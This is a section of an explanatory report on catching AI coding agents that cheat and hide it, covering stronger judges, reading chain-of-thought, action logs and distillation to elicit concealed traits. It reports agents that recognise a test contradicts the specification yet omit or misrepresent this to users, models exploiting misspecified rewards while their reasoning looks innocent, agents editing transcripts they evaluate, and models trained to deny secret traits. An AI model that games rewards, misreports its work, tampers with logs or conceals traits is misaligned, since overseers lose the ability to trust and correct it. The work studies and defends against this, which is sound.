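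### Judges with more time and better instructions

One improvement OpenAI is exploring is a judge with more computing time than the model it judges. Such a judge could read every change, run the program itself and time it without using the agent's script, which should make it considerably more likely to notice an omission.

A more capable judge gains little from material that doesn't contain the evidence. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026), two models looked for exploits by reading other models' written reasoning. The stronger model scored only 0.09 and 0.12 higher on average on two measures of detection that run from 0 to 1. It did no better than the weaker model on a task in which the reasoning rarely mentioned the behavior that earned the reward.

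Better instructions may help as much as more computing time. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reports and work records and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It caught 60 percent of them. A detector that used the same model to check each claim for specific kinds of error caught 87 percent and raised fewer false alarms. The detector looks for false claims, not omissions, but a developer could write similar instructions for a judge that starts from the records.

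### What written reasoning can reveal

A model's written reasoning sometimes contains what its report leaves out. Ozer and Nti had two judge models read the reasoning and the report from each of their 467 cheating episodes. In 97 percent of the episodes, the agent's reasoning recognized that the test contradicted the specification. In 34 percent, the agent recognized this and then either said nothing about it to the user or misrepresented the program. This happened in 82 percent of Gemini 3.6 Flash's cheating episodes and in none of Kimi K3's 83, where the agent always disclosed its special case at least partly.

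Written reasoning can be misleading, even though these figures make it look like an excellent check. Yan and Hewitt trained three openly available models on rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit and the reward favored exceeding it. The trained models wrote answers up to three times the limit, while their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. Across three tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18 percent of the episodes with an exploit.

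The difference probably lies in how the models came to cheat. Ozer and Nti's agents met a contradiction during the task and had to work out what to do about it, so the problem appeared in their reasoning. Yan and Hewitt's models had acquired a habit in training and didn't need to reason about it. If the same applies to confessions, a model's reasoning will reveal planned omissions more reliably than habitual ones learned in training. A judge shouldn't treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof that a report is complete.

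Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had a language model compare high-scoring and low-scoring answers from training and describe what the reward seemed to favor. They then trained a new copy of each model to mention this description in its reasoning. The monitor flagged 85 percent of the new copies' exploits, but it also raised more false alarms about models that had learned from a correct reward, especially on a task that involved scoring other models' answers.

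A judge can read the reasoning and the confession together. When Barak and colleagues gave confessions to a monitor, it did worse in many tests than a monitor given the reasoning, but in some cases confessions improved detection. Many of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced an answer, which confessions aren't designed to report. Confessions also work for models that write no reasoning.

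### Action logs

A log of actions doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself, so it can reveal violations that appear in neither the reasoning nor the report. The log still has to be interpreted correctly. In Ghosh's main test, fixed rules applied to the log and related records caught 27 of the 55 cheats. A language model caught all 55, because it could recognize a special case that didn't copy any text from the test. In a later trial, the language model missed a logged attempt to use the network, which was probably a routine check for software updates. Ghosh concludes that a judge should use the log as evidence rather than be replaced by it.

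Logs can be unreliable too. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents in one incident had made small edits to about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the log on a separate machine and signing each entry so that later changes are detectable. Sonnet did not edit its own transcript in any of 40 trial runs where it could have.

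### Asking a second model about the first

If a model won't reveal something about itself, a developer can train another model on its answers and question that one instead. This is a use of distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) tested whether a student would pick up the teacher's hidden traits faster than the habit of hiding them.

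Prasanna and colleagues used 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B as teachers. Other researchers had given each version a secret trait, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, and had trained it to deny having one. The students were copies of the original Llama, trained on the teachers' replies to ordinary requests. The team then asked the teachers and students the same 50 questions, with three different system prompts.

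| System prompt | Teachers' admission rate | Students' admission rate |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 4% | 16% |
| Prompt encouraging honesty | 7% | 40% |
| Direct question about hidden traits | 22% | 65% |

The students' figures are averages of the highest rate each reached during training. For some traits, the rate rose and then fell, perhaps because the student learned the trait first and learned to conceal it later. Removing every reply that openly displayed the trait made no significant difference, so the students weren't just describing examples they had seen.

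An admission is useful only if a student of an innocent teacher wouldn't make it too. Prasanna and colleagues therefore trained a student on a teacher with no secret trait and asked it about all 14 traits. Under direct questioning, it admitted 12 of them at most 1.5 percent of the time, but it admitted encouraging emotional attachment and promoting itself 16.5 percent of the time each. When pressed to name a goal, the student tended to invent one about keeping users engaged or advertising its developer. Most of this came from the question, since the original Llama admitted the two traits 9 and 6.5 percent of the time before any distillation. Students whose teachers really had these traits admitted them 100 and 97 percent of the time, so a developer could still tell the difference by comparing a student with a control trained on an innocent teacher.

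The method reveals a model's general tendencies but not what it did in a particular episode. A student might report a tendency to tamper with tests, and the developer would then know to examine the timing script more closely. The student couldn't report whether the coding agent had edited the clock in the route-planning program, because it took no part in that episode.

It also worked much less well in two other settings. A student that was a smaller Llama model admitted the traits 18 percent of the time under direct questioning, less often than the teachers did. When the teachers had learned concealment through a different training method, the rate rose only from 0.3 to 7 percent. Prasanna and colleagues therefore recommend using an earlier version of the suspect model as the student, although an earlier version of a very capable model may already have some of the abilities needed to evade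 an audit.
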